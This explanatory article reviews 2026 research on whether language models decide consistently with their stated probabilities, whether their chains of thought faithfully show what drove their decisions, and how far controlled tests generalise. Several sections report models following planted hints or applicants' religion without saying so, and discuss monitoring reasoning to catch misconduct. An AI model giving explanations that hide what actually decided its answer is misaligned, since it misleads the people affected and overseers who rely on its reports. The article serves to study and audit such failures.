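Some organisations need small models because their data cannot leave the premises or larger models cost too much. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student has passed none of nine first-year courses and the model must decide whether to provide academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should provide support if it puts the probability of dropout above about 9%.

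When the models answered without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Adding the payoffs to the prompt also shifted the stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between responses. Asking for a chain of thought cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the models, but the smaller models still made many errors.

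The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the desired behaviour. Each example paired the probability the model had originally stated with the action the threshold rule required. After training, three of the models that wrote out their reasoning broke the rule in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wordings. The improvement carried over well to new subject areas but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs. Models trained to answer directly still made errors in 16% to 43% of decisions when a whole type of payoff description was new to them.

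Another test replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text, so there was no threshold to apply. Without training or a chain of thought, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of prompts. After training, five of the six models reached at least 93%. Using one trained model to check for the costs and another to make the decision worked best.

### When nobody states the costs

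Triage prompts often don't specify how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, so an auditor can't calculate the correct threshold. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a way to test consistency without knowing that threshold. The researchers asked whether any roughly rational decision-maker, however it weighed the two errors, could hold the stated probabilities and make the same choices.

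**Sufficiency** requires the stated probability to reflect all the information the model uses about whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model gives a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses some of them and clears the rest. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to have the disease more often than those it cleared, the model used information that its stated probability didn't reflect.

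**Monotonicity.** As the stated probability rises, the choices should move towards the actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

The researchers applied both tests to GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were simplified diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children, and the models could defer instead of diagnosing. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Knowing a model's choice as well as its stated probability improved predictions of the illness by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Only one combination, Llama on the fever task, clearly failed the monotonicity test.

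These failures complicate applying the threshold rule outside the model. If the model's choice contains useful information that its stated probability omits, a program that uses only the probability loses that information. Even a model that deliberately misreported its probabilities could pass both tests.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same models and tasks to estimate the costs implied by each model's choices. They also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, gave the model's actual choice. For the last column, the researchers put the model's own probability into the decision prompt and re-estimated the costs.

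| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs estimated from its choices | Costs estimated after adding its probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities predicted their decisions poorly. The estimated costs predicted them better, but partly because the models deferred almost every time in some settings, which made those decisions easy to predict. Reminding a model of the probability it had stated made its decisions much more consistent, but also made it defer less. Deployers who add this reminder should therefore retest the system, because the reminder can change decisions as well as make them easier to audit. Stating the desired costs usually moved the models'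 choices in the right direction, though often too little or too far, and sometimes moved them in the wrong direction.

The way a model weighs different errors by default can be dangerous. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, caught only 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier study of the triage cases. In the newer triage study, Yamin and colleagues argue that this was largely because of how the model weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. GPT-5-mini, the model that the service reportedly used, was good at ranking patients by risk, and it caught many more emergencies when the prompt said that a miss was five or ten times worse than a false alarm. They could not test the version of ChatGPT Health used in the earlier study because it was no longer available. The evidence is also limited because the 64 clear emergencies seem to be just four written cases, each in 16 versions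 that vary details such as the patient's race and sex.

### Why the results differ

Stronger models and longer reasoning explain only some of the pattern. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini followed the stated costs closely in triage, but on HLE its choices matched the rule in only 26% of cases when the penalties were high. The reasoning settings may have differed, but so do the tasks. In triage, the model judges a patient and chooses between two ordinary answers, while on HLE it has to judge its own answer and decide whether to withhold it.

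Moon's results suggest that models have particular trouble judging their own answers. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded to the threshold when the prompt told them the probability that an answer was correct. When they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share they declined by only about 3 percentage points.

Not every model tends to answer, and those in the diagnosis tasks sometimes deferred almost every time. A deployer therefore can't know whether a model will be too bold or too cautious without testing it on the kind of decision it will make.

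All of these tasks are much simpler than most real decisions. The model gets a short description, there are only two possible states, and a single ratio represents the stakes. A doctor may have to choose among several diagnoses, can order another test before deciding, and may consider a missed diagnosis far worse for a frail patient than for a healthy one. These experiments do not show whether models stay consistent over a series of such decisions. They also did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

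### Consistent but wrong

A model can follow the threshold rule perfectly and still make bad decisions, because its probabilities may be wrong. Suppose a hospital considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 9%. The model gives each of 100 patients a 5% chance of needing emergency care and, following the rule, sends them all home. If 15 of them do need it, the total harm is 150, counting each miss as 10 and each false alarm as 1. Referring all 100 would have produced 85 false alarms, for a total of only 85. The weights given to the two errors may also be wrong. If the hospital had told the model that misses and false alarms were equally bad, the threshold would have been 50%, and the model would have sent everyone home even with accurate probabilities of 15%.

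The first of these problems is realistic. In the triage study, the models ranked patients by risk very well, but most of their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a sample of local cases and choose the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost for that sample. In the example above, this might mean referring everyone the model gives at least a 3% chance. The method works without accurate probabilities, provided that the ranking is good and the relationship between stated and actual risk stays stable.

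The relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy can change even between two sets of trivia questions. Moon adjusted models' confidence to match their accuracy on one set, then used the adjusted confidence to decide which questions they should answer in another. With a threshold of 75%, the models scored worse than if they had declined every question.

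## Does a model's explanation show why it decided?

A bank's model rejects a loan application and generates the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high. The bank can check the debts, but even if the figure is right, something else may have led to the rejection. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision. Researchers test this by changing something and running the model again.

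In tests from 2026, models often failed to mention factors that had changed their answers, and many of the reasoning steps they wrote made no difference to the result. The rates vary so much between models, tasks and methods that no single figure describes how faithfully language models explain their decisions.

### Three tests on one loan

Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,150 towards debts, so their debt-to-income ratio is 43%. The model writes a chain of thought, refuses the loan and gives the ratio as the decisive reason.

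A tester can check a model's explanation by adding a hint to the loan application, such as "A senior underwriter thinks this loan should be approved." If the model rejected the loan without the hint but approves it with the hint, and its reasoning mentions only the applicant's steady job, the reasoning has left out what changed the decision. Testers count only the cases where the hint changes the answer, because otherwise there is no influence to mention.

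**Deleting or corrupting a step.** The tester leaves the application unchanged and edits the chain of thought, either deleting the sentence about the ratio or changing 43% to 23%. The model then continues from the edited text. If it still refuses the application, its decision did not depend on that sentence.

**Changing the facts.** The tester edits the application itself, cutting the debt payments to $1,150 so that the ratio really is 23%. If the model still refuses, the ratio was not decisive.

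A model can pass one test and fail another. If it takes the ratio from the application and decides to refuse before writing anything, editing the application will change the decision but editing the sentence in its reasoning won't. The explanation then names the right factor, even though the written reasoning didn't affect the decision. Another model might depend on every sentence it writes and still never mention the underwriter.

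### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

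Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

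How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of hints from a stolen answer key, but only 54% of those from a Stanford professor and 36% of those claiming that the model had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation. Given this last result, if an office shows a model the previous decision on a file, the model may follow that decision without mentioning it.

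DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests. The definition alone can change the score considerably. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored one set of responses in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under another. Some methods count any mention of the hint, while others require the reasoning to show that the answer depended on it. "The professor prefers B, but I will work it out myself" could pass the looser standard and fail the stricter one.

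An auditor who sees only a model's final answer, and not the chain of thought before it, would miss most of the evidence that a hint influenced the model. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer. The models were not necessarily concealing the hints, because they were prompted for an answer and not for a list of influences.

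A model that scores well on planted hints tends to mention that kind of influence, but it could still omit others.

### Deleting and corrupting steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence of reasoning at a time from the responses of 16 models. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions.

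Claude's medical reasoning may have scored low because it contained more evidence than it needed, rather than because it had no effect on the answer. If a doctor lists five signs of a blocked artery, crossing out one will rarely change the diagnosis. Kimi-K2.5 relied heavily on its reasoning to solve school maths problems, even though removing any one sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. It solved 2% of the problems when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could reason first.

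Single steps mattered more when the evidence conflicted, as in a film review that praises the story and condemns the acting. Three models whose answers otherwise rarely depended on a single step changed their answers 28% to 35% of the time on such reviews. Many loan and triage decisions also involve conflicting evidence. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

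In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Jia and Mu took questions that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths (where its normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on general knowledge (74.8%) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems (57.9%). It therefore relied more on its written reasoning where it found the task harder.

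The maths errors were wrong numbers and the others were misleading statements, and this difference could have explained the pattern. But when Jia and Mu inserted wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, the rate rose to 64.5%. The pattern also appeared in a small Llama model and, more weakly, in a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, which resisted the errors better.

They see a problem with monitoring a model by reading its reasoning, whether the task is easy or hard. On easy tasks, the answer depends little on the written reasoning, so reading it reveals little about the answer. On hard tasks, the answer does depend on the reasoning, but an error there may affect the answer before anyone can intervene. This second problem is less serious for a loan or a benefit claim, where a reviewer can read the reasoning before the decision takes effect.

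Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This can be consistent with the finding that reasoning matters more on hard tasks, although the two seem to conflict. A model that cannot solve a problem without written steps may depend on those steps unless it has a hint to use instead.

### Changing the facts

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones, and it was higher on harder questions.

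The researchers conclude that models can reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. However, an unsure model may change its answer after almost any edit. They also reworded the questions without changing their clinical content, and the table compares the two results.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
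| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposedly important concept. Some of the 23.3% is therefore probably instability, and even fewer concepts may have really mattered. But a concept can influence a decision without being necessary for it. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from a case. The lead of myasthenia gravis over rival diagnoses fell sharply in both a Qwen model and BioMistral. The drop was larger in Qwen, but only BioMistral changed its diagnosis. A test that records only changed answers would have missed the effect on Qwen.

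Changing one fact in a model's input and comparing its decisions can reveal an influence that its explanation leaves out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other, but its reasoning never mentioned religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the application it rejected and as outweighed by good credit in the one it approved.

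One such pair could be due to chance, so the researchers compared 2,500 pairs. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models tested favoured women for loans by roughly 2 to 3 points and usually didn't cite gender, and two favoured applications in formal English. These effects are small, so most applicants would have received the same decision regardless, but a refused applicant can't tell from the explanation whether they would have been approved otherwise.

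Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count such mentions as disclosure. But if demographics did affect the decision, an explanation that calls them irrelevant is more misleading than one that omits them.

Explanations still contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answered a case and explained its answer, and a second model tried to predict how the first would answer a related case, such as a heart patient with somewhat different details. Reading the explanation improved the predictions for every model evaluated. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's behaviour in general and still omit the factor that decided a particular case.

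### Is unfaithful reasoning still informative?

Barez and colleagues argue that a readable chain of thought is not enough to explain a decision. They say a faithful explanation must include all the critical causes, and its steps must follow proper standards of reasoning and affect the conclusion. They do not expect it to describe every internal computation.

They worry mainly about misplaced trust, since people tend to believe a coherent rationale. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did. Their argument implies that an auditor should treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. For example, a refusal letter that cites debt is not evidence that religion played no part in the decision.

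METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more optimistic view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model needs for complicated work, and asks whether it contains enough information to catch behaviour that matters. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that the models could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher.

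The models often failed to mention using a clue. But when a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, they almost always wrote out the steps of deciphering it. Among 21,272 such responses, METR found only three that plausibly showed neither the steps nor any mention of the clue. A separate model that read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used one, and it did about as well on simple clues.

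The detector also cleared 96.2% of the responses that had used no clue, but it could still produce many false alarms when hidden clues are rare. If 100 of 10,000 decisions involved a hidden clue, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so about one flag in five would be correct.

METR's results give auditors a good reason to keep a model's full reasoning and search it for signs of complicated misconduct, such as working out how to get round a rule. They are less relevant to bias in lending. A model that gets an impossible maths problem right without a valid derivation leaves an obvious gap in its reasoning, but an applicant's religion can influence a model without any extra steps, and the model's paragraph about debt then looks much like an honest one.

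*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, and finds that incompleteness accounts for part of the apparent unfaithfulness. The objection is fair for reasoning in general, since any readable account must leave things out, but it is less persuasive when the omitted factor changed the outcome and the applicant had a right to know about it. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring.

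### When several explanations fit the same data

Even if the bank proves by experiment that late payments caused the refusal, it still doesn't know why people with late payments tend to default. Mukundan and colleagues show that the bank may be unable to learn this from the records, however much of the model's computation it can see.

Let o stand for everything the bank has recorded and z for a hidden explanation, such as carelessness or a past illness. A theory about the hidden part assigns a probability q(z | o) to each explanation, given the records. The combined probability is

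p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

For any given record o, the probabilities q(z | o) add up to one across the hidden explanations z. Summing p(o)q(z | o) over those explanations therefore gives p(o), the pattern in the records, whichever theory the bank chose. Unless something else restricts q, every theory fits the records equally well.

For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 borrowers with late payments later default. Perhaps all 1,000 are careless with money, or perhaps they all fell behind during an illness and the 300 who defaulted were those who fell ill again. Both accounts fit the records, and a million more records of the same kind would not show which is true. Inspecting the model would not show this either, only how much weight it gives to late payments.

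The forecast of a 30% default rate may still be sound, and the bank can use it if its decision would be justified under either explanation. But the bank can't use the forecast to call an applicant irresponsible. To support that claim, it would need a different kind of evidence, such as employment or medical records, or a well-founded assumption that rules out other explanations.

The same problem arises when an auditor studies a model's past decisions. If every applicant with high debt also lives in one district, the auditor can't tell from the log whether debt or address led to the refusals. The auditor can get the missing evidence by changing the address, keeping the debt the same and running the model again, though no similar experiment can reveal an applicant's character.

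### What an explanation can support

An explanation is most useful for finding factual errors, because a reader can check its statements against the file whether or not the explanation shows why the model decided. If a triage model cites a drug allergy but the record mentions only a possible drug reaction, the clinician can correct the mistake. The hospital should then run the case again, since the model may make the same recommendation for other reasons.

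A model's explanation can give someone a starting point for contesting a decision. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), however, an imagined clinician asks a model what it would recommend if the patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, were normal and everything else stayed the same. The model replies that it depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards urgent treatment, which gives the clinician nothing definite to check. Rerunning the case several times with a normal troponin result would be much better evidence of how troponin affects the recommendation than the model's prediction about itself.

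Developers can build such checks into a system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) did this for money-laundering alerts, and its measure of whether explanations responded properly to the removal of evidence rose from 0.57 to 0.76. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvement on one measure may not carry over to others. Deployers also can't rely on developers to have done the testing, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

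Mukundan and colleagues argue that, whatever the law requires, an institution should have to justify its claim about a person rather than leave the person to disprove it. If a bank calls an applicant unreliable, the applicant needs reasons, a chance to challenge the assumptions behind them, and a reviewer with the power to change the decision.

To help reconstruct a decision later, the deployer should save the model's original reasoning along with its answer, where the developer makes that reasoning available. An explanation the model writes months later is new text and may differ from what it wrote at the time. Sometimes there is little to save, as when GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of Basu and Chakraborty's medical questions with a single letter. A full record of the inputs and model version is more useful than the explanation, because an auditor can use it to rerun the case, changing one fact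 at a time.

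## What can a controlled experiment show, and what does it leave open?

Rerunning a loan application with one fact changed is a small controlled experiment. It can isolate the cause of a decision, and other people can repeat it with the same inputs and model version.

The result of a controlled experiment applies only to the cases in the experiment. A claim about how well the model will work in a court, a law firm or a hospital needs further evidence. Some tests make a system look better than it is even on the cases they include.

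### One case, 61 judges and GPT-5

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an invented case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is badly hurt in a car accident while her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. In the case materials, Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap.

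The experiment varied three things:

- The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both friends lived.
- The accident happens in Kansas while both friends live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
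- Either the injured woman or the driver is the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

The experiment used eight versions of a legal case, each with a correct answer that the researchers fixed in advance. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times, and all 200 decisions followed the law, compared with 52% of the judges' decisions. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a statistically significant preference for the sympathetic party. Because the researchers controlled what changed between versions, they could attribute GPT-5's choices to the legal doctrine and the facts that doctrine makes relevant.

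The experiment also showed that the judges chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, 69% of the time, although it was correct only 54% of the time. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to cut an injured person's compensation.

Even a controlled experiment may not isolate a single cause. The judges followed the law more often in Wyoming, which has a firm rule, than in South Dakota, which has a flexible standard. But Wyoming's law also focuses on the place of the accident, while South Dakota's focuses on the parties' home. The experiment can't show which difference explains the result.

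Posner and Saran give several reasons for not using real cases. A researcher cannot change the parties' characters or the applicable law in a real case while holding everything else fixed. The correct answer is often disputed, so there is no clear standard to score against. The model may have read the judgment during training. Most disputes end without a published opinion, so published cases are an unusual sample.

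Even in an invented case, the correct answer can be open to argument. Under South Dakota's standard, judges weigh several connections, including the place of injury, and the law of the parties' shared home state is only likely to apply. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, car rental and medical treatment all took place there. Posner and Saran doubt that this was a mistake. If the versions count equally, their figures imply that the judges followed the law 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. More than two-thirds of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges therefore comes from the South Dakota versions, where the correct answer is debatable.

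It is also unclear whether a good judge should follow rules strictly. In an earlier experiment with a war crimes case, both GPT-4o and law students followed precedent more strictly than professional judges did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He expects judges to use AI as an aid but does not expect it to replace them soon.

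The 200 decisions are GPT-5's repeated answers to eight versions of one dispute. They are strong evidence that GPT-5 handles this dispute consistently, but much weaker evidence about other disputes. DeLLMa's 120 farm problems have a similar limit, since they tested only one ranking of seven fruits.

### From the test to the cases in use

Suppose a test sorts cases into types, such as easy and hard, and measures accuracy on each. Accuracy in use is then the average of these figures, weighted by how often each type occurs in use:

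accuracy in use = Σ (share of cases in use that are of type k) × (accuracy on type k)

If a model gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard cases right, its overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases. When 80% of cases are easy, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. When only 30% are easy, its accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%, even though it is just as accurate on each type of case as before.

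The mix of cases affects the result in the judicial experiment too. GPT-5 decided each version equally often, but more judges decided some versions than others. Weighting the versions equally raises the rate at which judges followed the law from 52% to 61% and reduces GPT-5's lead from 48 points to 39.

An average can also hide a complete failure. GPT-4.1, an older model, followed the law in 50% of its decisions overall, but it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, perhaps because it always favoured the law of the parties' home state.

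The formula works only if the test covered every type of case that occurs in use. GPT-5 received settled findings of fact, arguments from both sides and the full text of every authority those arguments cited, so it never had to find the relevant law or decide which witness to believe. If 10% of a court's cases were of an untested type, and the model was right in 88% of the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 89%.

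Accuracy within each type must also be the same in use as in the test. A "hard" case at a specialist hospital may be harder than a "hard" case in the test, and a model may do worse on a patient's hurried description than on a clinician's tidy summary of the same illness. Finer categories can help, but each one contains fewer test cases. If a test has 200 cases and only 40 are hard, 60% accuracy on the hard ones has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. For an organisation where 70% of cases are hard, that uncertainty alone means accuracy in use could be between about 60% and 80%.

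### Randomised trials with people

When people work with a model, the result also depends on how they use it. A randomised trial can measure this, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several problems that are particularly likely in trials of AI systems.

A developer may update a model during a trial without changing its name or telling the researchers. People who joined before and after the update would then have used different systems, and the average result might not describe either one. The guidelines recommend keeping the model version fixed and checking for changes.

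An experiment can understate the benefit of AI if people in the control group use it anyway. Suppose AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 60% to 80%, but 40% of the doctors in the control group also use it and benefit equally. The control group will then get 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 80% = 68% right, and the apparent benefit will be 12 points instead of 20. Removing those doctors from the analysis could make the estimate worse, because doctors who seek out AI may differ from the rest. The guidelines recommend tracking actual use but comparing everyone in the groups they were randomly assigned to. This keeps the comparison fair, but it measures the effect of offering AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it.

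METR (2026) had a related problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In its earlier study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

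Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those for which AI seemed most useful. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Random assignment could not correct for these selection effects because they occurred before the tasks were assigned.

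**Unrepresentative users.** In a randomised study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people reproduced the computational results of 20 published papers with and without AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The agents reduced completion time by a statistically significant amount. But there were only five participants, all of whom co-authored the study. They knew what it was testing and probably knew more about the agents than most researchers do. The study is good evidence that such people can benefit, but it leaves open how much others would.

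A trial of "AI assistance" usually tests one model with particular instructions, settings and user training. A hospital that buys the same model and uses the default settings is using a different system. If the AI group also took a training course that the control group did not, the trial can't separate the benefit of the model from that of the course. The guidelines therefore treat a single study as evidence about one configuration. They are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better trials.

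### Why good results may not add up

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) examines arguments that depend on several studies. A law firm might reason that a model scores well on legal questions, that a research tool built on it will therefore write good memos, and that lawyers will catch the remaining errors. Even if a sound study supported each claim, the overall conclusion could still be unsupported.

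In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos written by a tool that searches for its own sources. Together these figures would suggest that the final memos are very reliable, even if the tool failed to find a decisive case on 20% of requests and left those memos seriously incomplete. Neither study would detect this problem, because the benchmark did not test searching and the reviewers were checking the citations that appeared in the memos.

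When one study builds on another's result, Reynolds suggests looking for such gaps by comparing the system tested, the kind of cases, the working conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. Broad labels such as "legal tasks" can make very different studies look as if they fit together.

A similar gap has appeared in real products. Vendors of legal research tools claimed that because the tools searched trusted databases, their answers were free of hallucinations (invented or false statements). Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

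Two studies can also match on all five points and still give a wrong answer together. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the final memo after review. The probability of a given final result is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The term P(Z | D = d, B) means that the firm needs to know how well review works for systems with that particular benchmark score. An average over all systems will do only if the score makes no difference to review once the state of the draft is known.

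Suppose a weak system produces 40 faulty drafts in every 100, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 95% of them. A strong system produces 10, but its errors are mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch 70%. Across both systems, reviewers catch 45 of 50 faulty drafts, or 90%. If a firm applied that average to each system, it would expect 4 faulty memos per 100 to remain after review with the weak system and 1 with the strong one. It would then choose the strong system, even though that system actually leaves 3 and the weak one leaves 2.

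Reynolds's main example is an Ontario employment law firm that tests a tool on its own work instead of relying on the benchmark. Lawyers list the decisive authorities for each request before seeing the tool's memo. Other people then score each memo before and after a lawyer reviews it. The firm wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect, and it accepts no citation that can't be traced to a source. The results in the table are invented to show how the method works.

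| Type of request | Drafts with a serious defect | Final memos with a serious defect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported: the rate is probably below 2.35% |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved: the rate could be as high as 3.11% |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected: the rate is probably above 5.9%, and two citations led nowhere |

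If the firm combined the two ordinary types of request, it would find defects in 19 of 400 final memos, or 4.75%. That figure would hide that the tool is good enough for one type and clearly not for the other. The results also don't show how a later version of the model or database would perform.

The firm's test does not confirm that the benchmark predicts good memos. The firm would have to test several systems and check whether those with higher benchmark scores wrote better memos. This hardly matters for a single firm, because it learns more from testing systems directly on its own work. The benchmark may still help it decide which systems to test.

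Reynolds accepts that existing theories of validity already have room for this idea, and it could be called ordinary good practice. The case for a separate check is that different organisations often produce the evidence. A developer tests the model, a vendor tests the product and a firm tests its reviewers, so nobody may be responsible for how the results fit together. The figures are invented, so they are not evidence of how often real arguments fail in this way.

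### Leaked answers

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested how well four models could predict whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. A forecaster's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen completed trial as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The public registry contained part of the answer. For a trial that stopped early, it lists the number of patients who had joined by then, which tends to be low. Dividing this number by the planned enrolment, without using a model, scored 0.755. The planned enrolment alone, which is known at the start, scored 0.455. Randomly splitting the registry into training and test data would not reveal the problem because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, both parts can contain the same flaw.

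The language models did not depend much on this number, since removing it lowered their scores by only 0.024 to 0.051. However, they often recognised the trials. They gave the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials without seeing the title, registry number or enrolment.

Fezzi then tested the models on 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. With enrolment removed, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.844 on the original trials to 0.647, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 0.899 to 0.722. The models therefore seem to have some real skill, but much less than their scores on the original trials suggest.

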